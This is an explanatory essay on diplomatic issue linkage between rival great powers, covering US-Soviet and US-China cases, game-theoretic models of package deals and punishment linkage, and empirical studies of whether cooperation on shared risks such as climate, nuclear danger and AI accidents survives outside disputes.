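# Issue linkage between great powers: does cooperation on shared risks survive political disputes?

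## What issue linkage is and how to tell whether cooperation survived

Issue linkage, in diplomacy, means making what happens on one issue depend on what happens on another. In August 2022, for example, China stopped its climate talks with the United States in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. China regards Taiwan, a self-governing island, as its own territory. The visit had nothing to do with emissions, and China and the United States are the world's two largest emitters of greenhouse gases. China's announcement, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), lists stopping the climate talks last among eight measures and gives the visit as the reason for all of them.

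A shared risk is a danger that would harm both rivals and that both can reduce, such as climate change, accidental nuclear war, epidemics or accidents with advanced AI. An outside dispute is a quarrel about something other than the subject of the talks, as the quarrel over Taiwan was for the climate talks. China suspended those talks, meaning that it declared a halt but left open a return. (The ministry used the harsher word "canceling" only for three sets of military meetings.) The opposite policy is insulation, which some writers call compartmentalisation. It means keeping cooperation on one issue running whatever happens on the others. Half a century of talks, first between the United States and the Soviet Union and then between the United States and China, provides much but mixed evidence on whether rival great powers can insulate cooperation when a danger threatens both of them.

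Economists call it ringfencing when governments write a separate agreement for each issue. Vaaßen (2022), in *The scope of international agreements*, notes that such agreements are far more common than ones that pool several issues. But a separate agreement does little by itself to insulate an issue from other disputes. The climate talks had their own envoys and joint declarations, and China could still stop them over Taiwan.

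### Tactical and substantive linkage

*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines linkage as a state making its conduct on one issue contingent on another state's behaviour in a different area. The political scientist Ernst Haas defined it more narrowly, as bargaining that involves more than one issue. Stein's wider definition fits the August 2022 case better, because China responded to an act concerning Taiwan by stopping work on climate, and nobody was negotiating a package of the two issues that summer.

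Haas's lasting contribution was to distinguish tactical from substantive linkage. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) made linkage central to an explanation of why states build lasting institutions together, and cited a 1979 essay in which Kenneth Oye had discussed both kinds. Haas (1991) explained them with examples in *When Knowledge Is Power*.

In tactical linkage, a party ties together issues that are unrelated in substance to win a concession it could not get on one issue alone. Haas's example comes from the UN conference that wrote the law of the sea in the 1970s and early 1980s. Governments can regulate deep seabed mining without settling the right of ships to pass through straits, but the developing countries linked the two because they had no other way to make the stronger states accept international control of the mining.

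In substantive linkage, the parties tie issues together because they believe the issues are in fact connected. Haas's example was the transfer of technology to poorer countries. Experts in those countries had once treated foreign capital, patents, export markets and new factories as separate matters, but they came to see them all as means to technological self-reliance and to negotiate about them accordingly. Haas also described a mixed form, fragmented linkage, in which the members of a coalition share a goal but disagree about how the issues bear on it. That form matters more in large conferences than between two great powers.

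Haas argues that how long a deal lasts depends on the kind of linkage behind it. A deal that rests on tactical linkage lasts only as long as the interests that first produced it. Once the seabed no longer matters to one side, there is no reason to keep the straits in the bargain. But a party that believes two issues are in fact connected has a reason to keep them together even after the bargaining position changes.

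Haas also thought tactical linkage was used mostly by the weaker party, but the history of great-power diplomacy gives some reason to doubt this. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) describes how Richard Nixon, between 1969 and 1972, got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces still occupied. The United States was the stronger side. Nixon could have tried the same thing with Taiwan and South Korea, whose textiles posed a similar threat and over which he had similar leverage, but he refused. Musgrave concludes that leaders can link issues that have no intrinsic connection. This evidence suggests that leaders decide case by case whether to link issues, with an eye to their own domestic politics.

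The distinction depends on what the parties believe, and they may believe different things. When President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported fresh friction over US restrictions on advanced AI chips. An American official might hold that the chip controls have no bearing on talks about AI accidents, so anyone who raises them there is trying to win a concession. A Chinese official might sincerely reply that two states cannot work together on the safety of a technology while one of them tries to keep it from the other. Haas predicted that negotiations produce lasting agreements more often when both sides link issues in the same way. If so, a disagreement about whether a link is real makes lasting agreement less likely, apart from the effect of the underlying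 dispute.

### Why a shared risk looks easy to keep separate, and why it may not be

The case for optimism is that neglecting a shared risk harms both sides, so one would expect rivals to keep cooperating on it even while they fight over everything else. A government that lets the danger of accidental nuclear war grow in order to punish a rival also endangers its own cities. A tariff is a more natural weapon, because it hurts the other country's exporters and may even please some firms at home.

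One problem with that argument is that each state can hope the other will act. Suppose a safety measure costs the state that takes it 6 units and lowers the expected harm to each of the two states by 4. If both take the measure, each gains 8 at a cost of 6 and ends up 2 ahead. But a state that does nothing while its rival acts gains 4, and a state that acts alone loses 2. Whatever the rival does, a state is better off by 2 if it does nothing. Both sides lose if the risk goes unaddressed, as the optimist says, but each still has a reason to leave the work to the other, which economists call free-riding. Vaaßen summarises calculations by the economist William Nordhaus on climate change, in which no stable group of countries cuts emissions efficiently unless its members put trade penalties on those who stay out. In that model, addressing the shared risk requires linkage rather than insulation.

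The other problem is that the two sides rarely care equally about the common danger. Say that a programme of cooperation is worth 10 to one state and 2 to its rival. By stopping the programme, the rival loses 2 and inflicts a loss of 10. The state that cares more should then be willing to concede anything worth less than 10 to it on another issue to get the programme back. Because its concern gives the rival leverage, even a government that takes the danger seriously has a reason to hide how much it cares.

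Governments usually suspend talks about a risk, which is a much smaller step than abandoning efforts to reduce it. A state that stops climate meetings can still build wind farms for its own reasons, so the protest does it little harm. This may be why governments are tempted to suspend such talks, along with the fact that the talks are visible, the other side often wants them, and the damage from missing a few sessions is slow to appear.

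### Four measurements of survival

Because talks and the work they concern can part ways, the question "did cooperation survive?" needs splitting up. Four narrower questions are easier to answer:

1. Did the two sides hold their meetings?
2. Did each side keep the commitments it had already made?
3. Did information still flow between them in emergencies?
4. Did each state go on reducing the risk at home?

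Meetings are the easiest of these to count, but they are also the easiest to misread. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet the US defence secretary, which Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the first breakdown of those talks in a year. Yet one refused meeting is less than a suspension, since the next one may still go ahead. A meeting that takes place can also mislead. The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026) reported that China had told the United States it would call off a leaders' meeting planned for September 2026 if Washington approved new arms sales to Taiwan beforehand. The leaders did meet, but if the United States held back arms to save the summit, then the linkage succeeded, and a count of meetings would show only that diplomacy continued undisturbed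 that month.

Commitments can last after the meetings about them stop. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections did not resume, but Russia said when it announced the suspension that it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. Checking whether commitments lasted works only where a state has promised something definite. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Governments can keep that sort of agreement only by talking, so the first two questions have the same answer.

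Emergency communication needs to be assessed separately because it matters most when relations are worst. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a September 2026 agreement to create a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. It is easy to verify that such an agreement was signed, but the channel is tested only when something goes wrong during a dispute and an official has to decide whether to use it. Years without an emergency are therefore not evidence that the channel works or that it doesn't.

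What each state does at home is probably the most important of the four, because the danger depends on power stations, missiles and laboratories. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a government may have its own reasons to act, such as closing coal plants to clean the air over its cities or guarding its warheads more closely for fear of theft. If that work continues after talks stop, cooperation may have survived in substance, or the talks may never have contributed much. Nobody can observe what the state would have done without the talks, so the best substitute is to look for a specific change after the break, such as a joint project that lost its funding or a technical standard that one side dropped.

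The answers to the four questions can differ within a single episode. A state may publicly walk out of talks but quietly keep every limit it has agreed to, or attend every session while breaking its promises, so attendance alone does not show whether cooperation survived.

### Three causes of a breakdown

Even a clear breakdown is evidence about linkage only if an outside dispute caused it. Two other causes produce much the same headlines.

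Sometimes the parties fall out over the subject of the talks. In November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in Geneva on medium-range missiles because the United States had begun to deploy new missiles of that kind in Western Europe. Insulating the talks from other disputes would not have prevented the walkout.

In other cases a new government, or an existing one that has changed its policy, no longer wants the cooperation. In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord. He thought the agreement was a bad deal for American workers and had campaigned against it. The decision did not result from a dispute with China.

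A government's stated reason for halting cooperation is some evidence of the cause, though a government that has already lost interest may use an outside dispute as an excuse. The breadth of the halt is better evidence. China's measures of August 2022 covered migrants, drugs, criminal cases, military contacts and the climate, and separate disagreements are very unlikely to have ended cooperation on all of these on the same day. If the parties resume talks once tensions ease, without changing their positions on the subject itself, disagreement over that subject probably didn't cause the halt.

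Some disputes are only partly separate from the talks they interrupt, as when China halts military talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The sales are not on the agenda of a meeting about avoiding collisions at sea, but China's armed forces regard a war over Taiwan as the most likely way for the two militaries to end up fighting. It seems fair to count such a case as an outside dispute when the talks concern accidents or nuclear risk in general, but to treat it as weaker evidence than a climate negotiation that stopped for the same reason.

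### Timeline, 1969 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The United States and the Soviet Union open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on long-range nuclear weapons. |
| 1972 | Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sign the first SALT agreements in Moscow. The two governments also agree on rules to prevent incidents between their navies. |
| 1975 | The Jackson-Vanik amendment becomes US law and ties normal trade terms for the Soviet Union to freedom of emigration. |
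| 1979–1980 | President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev sign a second SALT treaty. Soviet troops enter Afghanistan, and Carter asks the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. |
| 1983–1987 | Soviet negotiators leave the Geneva missile talks. Nuclear negotiations resume in 1985 and lead to a treaty abolishing the two countries' medium-range land-based missiles. |
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade. China halts high-level military contacts and arms control consultations with the United States. |
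| 2014–2017 | President Barack Obama and Xi announce climate targets together. Trump later announces the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. |
| 2022 | China suspends climate talks in August over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two sides resume them in November. |
| 2023–2024 | President Joe Biden and Xi agree to restore military talks and to begin talks on AI, which open in Geneva in May 2024. In July China suspends arms control talks over arms sales to Taiwan. |
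| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua). |
| September 2026 | Meeting in Washington, they agree on a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News). |
| November 2026 | They meet in Shenzhen, for the third time in the year, with the dispute over AI chips unresolved (Ng). |

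## How joining issues can make an agreement possible

Linkage can stop cooperation, as it did in August 2022, but it can also produce an agreement where separate talks on each issue would fail. When Tollison and Willett wrote *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979), most of the linkages in the news looked like attempts by states to use their power on one issue to get their way on another, as when Henry Kissinger held back arms talks to influence Soviet conduct elsewhere. Their paper described another motive, taken from the theory of exchange. States can trade issues much as people trade goods. Each gives up something it values less for something it values more, so they can reach agreements they would otherwise miss.

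A package deal is an agreement that joins several issues so that each side gains overall, though it may lose on one of them.

### A worked example

The theory starts from the fact that each state has a veto. Nobody can make a great power sign a treaty, so it will sign only if it expects to be better off than without an agreement.

Suppose states A and B are discussing two issues. Issue X is a system of inspections that lowers the danger of accidental nuclear war. A gains 5 from it. B would be safer too, but it would have to open more of its secret sites than A would, so it loses 2 overall. Issue Y is a cut in A's tariffs on goods from B. B gains 6, and A loses 3 because the cut angers its manufacturers.

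| Proposal | A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +5 | −2 | B refuses |
| Y alone | −3 | +6 | A refuses |
| X and Y together | +2 | +4 | Both accept |
| X, Y and a political demand by B | −2 | +4, plus whatever the demand is worth to B | A refuses |

The package works because the two states lose on different issues. If B lost on both, joining the issues would not help. Many issues therefore can't be paired with X, since A has to find something that B wants and that A can bear to give.

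A could also pay B. Any sum between 2 and 5 would leave both sides better off with X alone. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, points out that governments rarely use direct cash payments in this way, though in principle they could. The tariff cut takes the place of this payment, but it may work less well. Abrego, Perroni and colleagues (1997), in *Trade and Environment*, found that linking trade to environmental talks with developing countries may be better than negotiating on the environment alone, but that negotiating compensation for those countries would be better still. It is hard to win domestic support for compensating a rival. The US Congress, for example, would probably refuse a president's request to pay China for accepting inspections.

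Suppose B notices how much A wants the inspections, so it also demands that A stop selling arms to one of B's neighbours. This would lower A's total by 4, from +2 to −2, so A refuses the whole deal. The two sides lose the inspections too, although neither has changed its view of accidental nuclear war.

If the demand is worth less than 4 to B, it destroys more value than it creates, and B should withdraw it once it believes that A will really refuse. But B may think A is bluffing, or B's leaders may have made the demand in public and be unable to back down. If the demand is worth more than 4, the two sides could in theory save the package by adding another issue. Suppose the demand is worth 7, so that B stands to gain 11 overall. B could then offer a further concession that benefits A by 5 and leaves B worse off by 5, so that A would gain 3 overall and B would gain 6. The negotiators would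 have to find such a concession and agree on it before one of them loses patience.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, put both effects into a single framework. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, as the tariff cut does here, but it can also shrink or destroy it, or help the more powerful side take more. Sebenius treated removing an issue as a negotiating move with the same range of effects, so persuading B to postpone the issue of arms sales may do as much to secure agreement on inspections as finding a new concession.

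### What a package costs

The table gives each state one veto, which makes the package look more likely to succeed than it is. In practice, several bodies within each state can block a deal, and adding an issue often adds more of them. Inspections concern the defence ministry, but a tariff cut also involves the trade ministry, manufacturers and their allies in the legislature. If three bodies must approve a deal and each independently has an 80% chance of saying yes, the deal passes only about half the time.

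A package can pass even when extra players can veto it. Musgrave models a president who makes proposals and a Congress and a foreign government that can each refuse them. Suppose policy on each of two issues runs from 0 to 1. The foreign government wants 0 on both, Congress wants 1 on both and the president wants one half on both. Existing policy is at three quarters on the first issue and one quarter on the second. Congress blocks any cut in the first and the foreign government blocks any rise in the second, so neither issue can move to the middle alone. Yet both accept a package that moves both issues to one half. The model assumes that each player prefers policy closer to what it wants, measured in a straight line, and the package reduces that distance from about 0.79 to 0.71 for both Congress and the foreign government.

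That result depends on the players disliking one large shortfall more than two moderate ones. If Congress just added up its shortfalls, the total would be one unit both before and after the package, so Congress would have no reason to agree.

Negotiating also takes time and staff. Conconi notes that these costs rise with the number of issues and parties, which may explain why states link issues more often in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. Sebenius added that negotiators need more information about what each side wants and may discover unforeseen connections between the issues. Tired negotiators can also add commitments with little substance. In a comparison that Conconi cites, 14 European Union trade agreements contained almost four times as many commitments outside the World Trade Organization's mandate as 14 American ones, but many of the European commitments were not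 legally enforceable.

The parties must also first agree to link the issues. Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, model this as a separate decision that comes before the bargaining and needs everyone's consent. They assume that a cautious state will vote to link only if its worst result from linked talks is better than its best result from separate ones, which is a demanding test. In the example above, the package gives B 4, but if B expects A to cut tariffs eventually anyway, separate talks might give it 6 and no inspectors.

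States can disagree about the order of talks for similar reasons. Conconi describes a model by the economist Brian Copeland in which a country that exports goods whose production pollutes heavily wants to settle free trade first. Once free trade is secure, everyone expects that country to pollute more, which strengthens its bargaining position in later talks on pollution. Countries that import those goods want to negotiate trade and pollution together. A government that says the two subjects are unrelated may therefore be expressing a principle or protecting its bargaining position.

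### When a compulsory tie helps or hurts

Linking issues can also discourage free-riding. In the earlier example of a safety measure, each state gained 2 if both acted, but a state that shirked while its rival acted gained 4. The two states could also agree to share a technology, worth 3 to each, only if both take the safety measure. A state whose rival acts would then gain 5 by acting and 4 by shirking, so it would do better to act.

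Carraro and Marchiori explain that states cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits of a safer climate, so they should link climate cooperation to something they can restrict to members, such as joint research or trade. But they warn that the link may reduce cooperation on the second issue, because some states that would have joined a research agreement will stay out of one that also obliges them to cut emissions.

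*Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2002) examines whether it helps to make the link between issues compulsory, using a model of three identical countries that trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution. The paper distinguishes linkage, where countries are free to bargain across issues, from a tie-in, a rule that forbids agreements on one issue alone, so that a country cannot have the trade agreement without the environmental one.

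An agreement among all three countries on both issues fails if one or more of them, called a blocking coalition, would do better by rejecting it, even after the others have responded as well as they can. The agreement can hold in one of the model's cases but fails in another. Imports make up 63 percent of demand for tradeable goods in the high-trade case and 10 percent in the low-trade case. The cases also differ in how much two countries gain by controlling pollution when the third does not. The numbers are each country's welfare.

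| Arrangement | High trade: country that leaves | High trade: each of the others | Low trade: country that leaves | Low trade: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on both issues | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| One leaves the environmental agreement only | 0.742 | 0.697 | 0.936 | 0.867 |
| One leaves both, and the others keep both | 0.642 | 0.695 | 0.923 | 0.866 |
| One leaves both, and the others keep trade only | 0.607 | 0.692 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
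| All keep trade, and nobody cooperates on the environment | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| Nobody cooperates on anything | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.863 | 0.863 |

Linking the environmental and trade agreements helps in the high-trade case. Without the link, a country can leave the environmental agreement, stay in the trade agreement and raise its payoff from 0.722 to 0.742. The other two might threaten to stop controlling pollution as well, but the threat is not credible because carrying it out would lower their own payoffs from 0.697 to 0.696, so the wider agreement collapses. With the link, a country that leaves one agreement loses both and its payoff falls to 0.642, so it stays.

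In the low-trade case, tying the agreements together does harm. A country that leaves both loses little trade and still benefits from the others' cleanup, so its payoff rises from 0.907 to 0.923. Without the tie, the others would respond by dropping their environmental cooperation and keeping only their trade agreement. That would give them 0.868 instead of the 0.866 they get by continuing both, and it would reduce the deserter's payoff to 0.859. This threat is believable, so no country leaves. With the tie, the others cannot keep trade alone, and giving up both agreements would leave them with 0.863. They therefore continue cleaning up, and the country that left is better off.

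Conconi and Perroni then ran the model on 190 combinations of two settings. The tie changed whether the full agreement could hold in 37 percent of them. In nine tenths of those it made an unstable agreement stable, and in one tenth it broke an agreement that would have held. These percentages don't measure how often each case occurs in the world. Some of the results also depend on the rule for dividing gains. Under two other bargaining rules, the tie makes no difference in the high-trade case. Conconi and Perroni conclude that a tie can help only with environmental problems that are small compared with the gains from trade, and is more likely to hinder agreement on something as broad as climate change, which weakens the case for using trade to force action on the largest shared risks.

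The blocking argument doesn't apply directly to two great powers, because if one deserts, no pair remains to continue cooperating. It fits climate change, where other large emitters have to decide how to respond, better than it fits a hotline between two capitals. Its point about threats does apply to two powers. A state that has linked every issue can respond to bad behaviour only by ending all cooperation, and its rival may doubt that it will.

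No one could impose such a rule on great powers either. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi, 2001) compares three legal regimes: one that makes cooperation in one area a condition of cooperation in another, one that forbids states to use sanctions in one area to enforce cooperation in others, and one that sets no restrictions. The third in effect applies to the United States and China, so each can tie or separate issues as it likes, and can change its mind.

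### Evidence from alliance and trade talks

According to the theory, an offer on a second issue can rescue a negotiation. This is hard to test because failed talks, unlike treaties, mostly leave no text. A researcher who looks only at treaties will find many examples of linkage but won't learn how often it failed.

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) examines linkage using data on both successful and failed attempts to form military alliances in Europe. The data on successful attempts come from a database of alliance treaties that records whether each treaty also contained promises of trade or aid. For the failed attempts, Poast searched published diplomatic histories and coded any offer of trade or aid he could identify. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies, but refused when Britain asked it to open those colonies to trade. In 1877 the British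 prime minister, seeking an alliance with Austria-Hungary against Russia, asked the Austrians, "How much money do you want?", but that attempt also failed.

The full data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 ended in agreement. Only 20 involved an economic offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid.

Negotiators may offer trade only when an alliance is nearly settled, which would make the offers seem more effective than they are. Poast addressed this problem by matching, or comparing each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not. When he later applied the method to the years before 1860, he matched negotiations on factors such as army size, shared borders, the number of participants, whether a major crisis was near, and whether the same group had negotiated before.

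Poast estimated that from 1860 to 1945, offering trade raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. But historians may have failed to record some offers in talks that came to nothing, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. When Poast allowed for such missing offers, the largest effect consistent with the data fell to 23 points. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, examines what happened after alliances were signed with buffer states, which are dangerous to defend because they lie between two rivals that have recently fought. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than others, and their allies were less likely to break the terms opportunistically.

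For 1815 to 1859, by contrast, the estimate is that a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast argues that European governments did not much value trade agreements until Britain and France signed a famous one in 1860. This fits the theory, since offering governments something they don't want can't win their agreement, but it also somewhat conveniently explains a result that would otherwise count against the theory. With only 12 trade offers in 130 years, either estimate could change a lot if historians found evidence of a few more. Matching also accounts only for recorded differences, so it can't adjust for whether two foreign ministers already trusted each other. The positive effect after 1860 is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

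The other main test concerns farming, which governments have found especially hard to open to foreign competition. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Statistical analysis showed that both were more willing to liberalise agriculture when an institution formally tied it to industrial trade. Case studies of key negotiations suggested that this is because farmers have much to lose in talks about rice or beef alone, and few others pay attention. Adding industrial goods to the deal gives manufacturers who want to export a reason to lobby for it, and brings ministries other than agriculture into the decision.

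Davis judged linkage by the institutional setting of the talks, while Poast recorded individual offers. Davis's approach makes it hard to separate the effect of joining the issues from other effects of negotiating inside a strong institution. But the institution matters to the argument because it makes the link credible. Manufacturers will lobby for farm concessions only if they believe their own gains depend on those concessions. Domestic support for linkage isn't automatic either. Boram Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, finds that environmental groups tend to support tying the environment to trade when they have outside connections through which they can press for enforcement, and to oppose it when they don't.

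Neither body of evidence involves rivals trying to reduce a shared danger. Poast studied states seeking allies, and Davis studied existing allies arguing about food. Poast argues that if linkage works where national survival is at stake, it should work in many other negotiations. But high stakes are only part of the difficulty between rivals. Trade concessions that would strengthen a friend if given to an ally may, if given to a rival, help pay for the missiles the state is worried about. The studies also test offers of benefits, so they provide little evidence about what happens when one side adds a hostile demand. They support the first three rows of the worked example better than they support any forecast about the last.

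### Whether rivals should try a package

There is still a good case for rivals to deliberately combine issues in one agreement. They often care unequally about a shared risk, so the state that cares less may need a reason to act. Paying it cash is politically impossible, and a concession on another issue may be the only inducement available. The concession also creates supporters at home. Few voters will ever demand inspections of missile silos, but if the treaty also opens a market, exporters will defend it long after it is signed. Each side will also have something to withhold if the other breaks its word.

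The best objection to joining issues is that the hardest one can delay or derail agreement on the most urgent one. If two governments could settle inspections in one year but need five to settle tariffs, joining the two issues leaves the danger that inspections would reduce in place for four extra years. In the meantime, a change of government or a quarrel over an island can end the whole negotiation. A government that has agreed to discuss tariffs to get inspections will also find it harder to justify refusing to discuss arms sales.

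Offering concessions in return for cooperation also gives the other side another reason to hide how much it cares about the shared risk. If B would accept the inspections with nothing in return but knows that A is willing to cut tariffs, it can claim that the inspections would leave it worse off by 2 and hold out for the tariff cut. A may then make a concession it didn't need to make, and B may demand another for cooperating on the next shared risk.

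Whether to link a measure to other issues therefore depends largely on whether it would pass alone. If it would, linking it to anything else puts it at risk without improving safety. If it has already failed alone, linking it risks little, and the worked example shows how a package might succeed. Governments usually have to guess which situation they are in. Trying the separate agreement first is a reasonable way to find out, if the danger allows for the delay.

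Packages can also hurt states that have no veto. In a model by the economist Nuno Limão, which Conconi describes, a large country gives a small one lower tariffs in return for cooperation on matters such as labour standards. The large country then has a reason to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because this makes the concession worth more. A bargain in which the United States limited arms sales to Taiwan in return for Chinese cooperation on nuclear risk would raise a similar but more serious problem, since it might benefit both signatories while harming Taiwan.

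A government that links two issues must also be able to keep other issues out of the deal. Musgrave concludes from Nixon's dealings with Asian allies that freedom from domestic pressure may help a leader resist linkage more than force it on others. Nixon could keep textiles out of his relations with Taiwan because he controlled the American agenda and Taiwan could not set it. A rival great power, however, can add its own demands to the negotiations even if the president objects.

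## How a breach on one issue can end cooperation on another

No court can make two great powers keep an agreement. Each complies only while it expects a breach to do it more harm than good, and much of that harm comes from the other side's response. One such response is punishment linkage, which means answering a breach on one issue by ending or reducing cooperation on another. Vaaßen notes that the economist Giovanni Maggi calls this enforcement linkage and treats it separately from the joint bargaining that produces a package deal. The threat of punishment linkage can sustain an agreement that would collapse by itself, but it can also bring down an agreement that was otherwise stable.

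### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. In the story that gives the game its name, police question two suspects separately. Each can shorten his sentence by confessing, but if both confess, both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. The safety measure discussed earlier, which each state would rather leave to its rival, presents the same dilemma.

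Players who meet only once have no reason not to cheat, but those who expect to meet again may have one, because cheating today can end later cooperation. Suppose cooperation is worth c to a state each year. If the state cheats, it gains t that year and nothing afterwards, because its rival stops cooperating for good. The state also values later years less. Its discount factor, d, is the value today of a benefit of 1 next year. It may be low because the state is impatient or because its leader doubts they will still be in office. Cooperation that never ends is then worth c + cd + cd² + … = c/(1−d), and the state cooperates if this is at least t.

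Suppose two rivals with d = 0.5 have two agreements. The first requires each state to warn the other before it tests a missile, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. This agreement is worth 4 a year to each state, and a state that cheats gains 5 once. The second requires both to keep their patrol boats away from a disputed island. It is worth 2 a year to each state, and a state that cheats gains 6 once.

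| Arrangement | Value of cooperating | Gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warnings alone | 4/(1−0.5) = 8 | 5 | Holds |
| Island agreement alone | 2/(1−0.5) = 4 | 6 | Fails |
| A breach of either ends both | 8 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 6 = 11 | Both hold |

The last row compares 12 with 11 because a state that will lose both agreements anyway does best to cheat on both at once. The missile agreement has 3 to spare and the island agreement falls short by 2, so together they hold with 1 to spare.

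Robert Axelrod studied how cooperation can arise when two players repeat a single prisoner's dilemma. In *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, McGinnis (1986) let the players take part in several such games at the same time, and showed that strategies linking the games can sustain cooperation in some games where cooperating would be irrational in isolation.

Economists worked out similar reasoning for firms that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high in all of them. The standard treatment is *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990). *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) illustrates that argument with two markets. In the first, two firms can keep prices high if d, the weight they give the future, is at least 0.5. In the second, that weight is d², as if the firms met half as often, so d must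 be at least about 0.707. If the firms pool the two markets, a d of about 0.618 is enough to keep prices high in both.

Bernheim and Whinston also found that linkage makes no difference when the firms and the markets are identical and costs don't change with scale. In the example, two linked copies of the island agreement would offer 8 for cooperating and 12 for cheating, so both would still fail. Punishment linkage can sustain cooperation only if cooperating on one issue is worth enough more than cheating on it to make up the shortfall on the other.

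In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) calls the margins a credibility surplus and a credibility deficit, and applies the idea to a government's dealings at home and abroad. A leader who breaks a promise to another country may lose the cooperation of partners at home, or the reverse. A surplus at one level can also make up for a deficit at the other. But Lohmann also identifies conditions under which governments do better to keep the two levels separate.

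One reason to keep issues apart is that linkage shrinks the margin by which cooperating beats cheating. That margin was 3 for the missile agreement alone and is 1 for the linked agreements. Suppose someone finds oil near the island, and the gain from cheating there rises from 6 to 8. Cheating on both agreements is now worth 13, against 12 for cooperating, so the oil discovery ends the missile warnings, though alone they would still be worth 8 against 5. Impatience has the same effect. If d falls to 0.4, perhaps because both leaders face difficult elections, cooperating on both is worth 10, against 11 for cheating, and both agreements fail. The missile agreement alone would survive, because cooperating would be worth 6.7 against 5.

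The threat also has to be believable, although carrying it out would endanger both sides. If both governments know they would quickly agree to restore the warnings, the threat to stop the warnings deters neither of them, and the island agreement is back to 4 against 6. So a government that promises never to suspend work on a shared risk can't use that work to discourage bad behaviour on other issues.

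### What false alarms do

So far each state has known exactly what the other did, but real governments often don't. The captain of a patrol boat that crosses the line near the island may be following orders or may be lost in fog.

Suppose that neither state ever cheats, but that each year there is a 2% chance of an event that looks like a breach of the missile agreement and a 20% chance of one that looks like a breach of the island agreement. If an apparent breach ends an agreement for good, the missile agreement lasts 50 years on average when it stands alone, and the island agreement lasts 5. If the two are linked, so that an apparent breach of either ends both, the chance of a year without one is 0.98 × 0.80, or 78.4%. Both agreements therefore have a 21.6% chance of ending each year, and they last about 4.6 years on average. Linkage shortens the island agreement only slightly but cuts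 the average life of the missile agreement by more than nine tenths. This calculation assumes that apparent breaches of the two agreements are independent. If every apparent breach of the missile agreement came in the same year as one of the island agreement, the linked agreements would still last only 5 years on average.

Thomas gives a similar example in which each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad shock. If the firms keep the markets separate, cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, in exactly one with probability 6/16 and in neither with probability 1/16. If they link the markets, a bad shock in either one ends cooperation in both. The probability that cooperation survives in both is still 9/16, but the probability that it survives in neither rises to 7/16.

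False alarms also make deliberate cheating more attractive, because a state gives up less by cheating if cooperation was likely to end soon anyway. With d = 0.5 and these alarms, the linked agreements are worth 6/(1 − 0.5 × 0.784), or about 9.9, which is less than the 11 from cheating. The bargain that held without false alarms therefore fails.

Linking the agreements could still work if the states were more patient. With d = 0.7, the linked agreements are worth 13.3, which is more than 11, while the island agreement alone would still fail at 4.5 against 6. Missile warnings alone would be worth 12.7, so by its own valuation a government gains 0.6 from linking the two, even though the warnings will probably last less than a tenth as long. This is because, with d = 0.7, a government gives a benefit 20 years away less than a thousandth of its full weight, though people who will be alive then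 might judge the bargain differently.

### Shorter suspensions and forgiveness

Governments seldom end cooperation for good, and suspending it does less damage. But the suspension has to last long enough for a state to lose more than it gains by cheating. Linked agreements need longer suspensions because the loss has to outweigh the large gain from cheating over the island. With d = 0.7 and the same alarms, a state that cheats on both agreements gains 11. If the suspension lasts two years, the state loses cooperation worth about 10.5, so it still benefits from cheating. If the suspension lasts three years, the loss is about 11.4 and the state no longer benefits.

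| | Missile warnings alone | Both agreements linked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm each year | 2% | 21.6% |
| Average time before a suspension | 50 years | 4.6 years |
| Shortest suspension that deters cheating | 1 year | 3 years |
| Share of years with cooperation | 98% | 61% |

Temporary suspensions therefore preserve much of the cooperation that a permanent breakdown would end, but the missile warnings still stop in about two years out of five, nearly always because of the dispute over the island.

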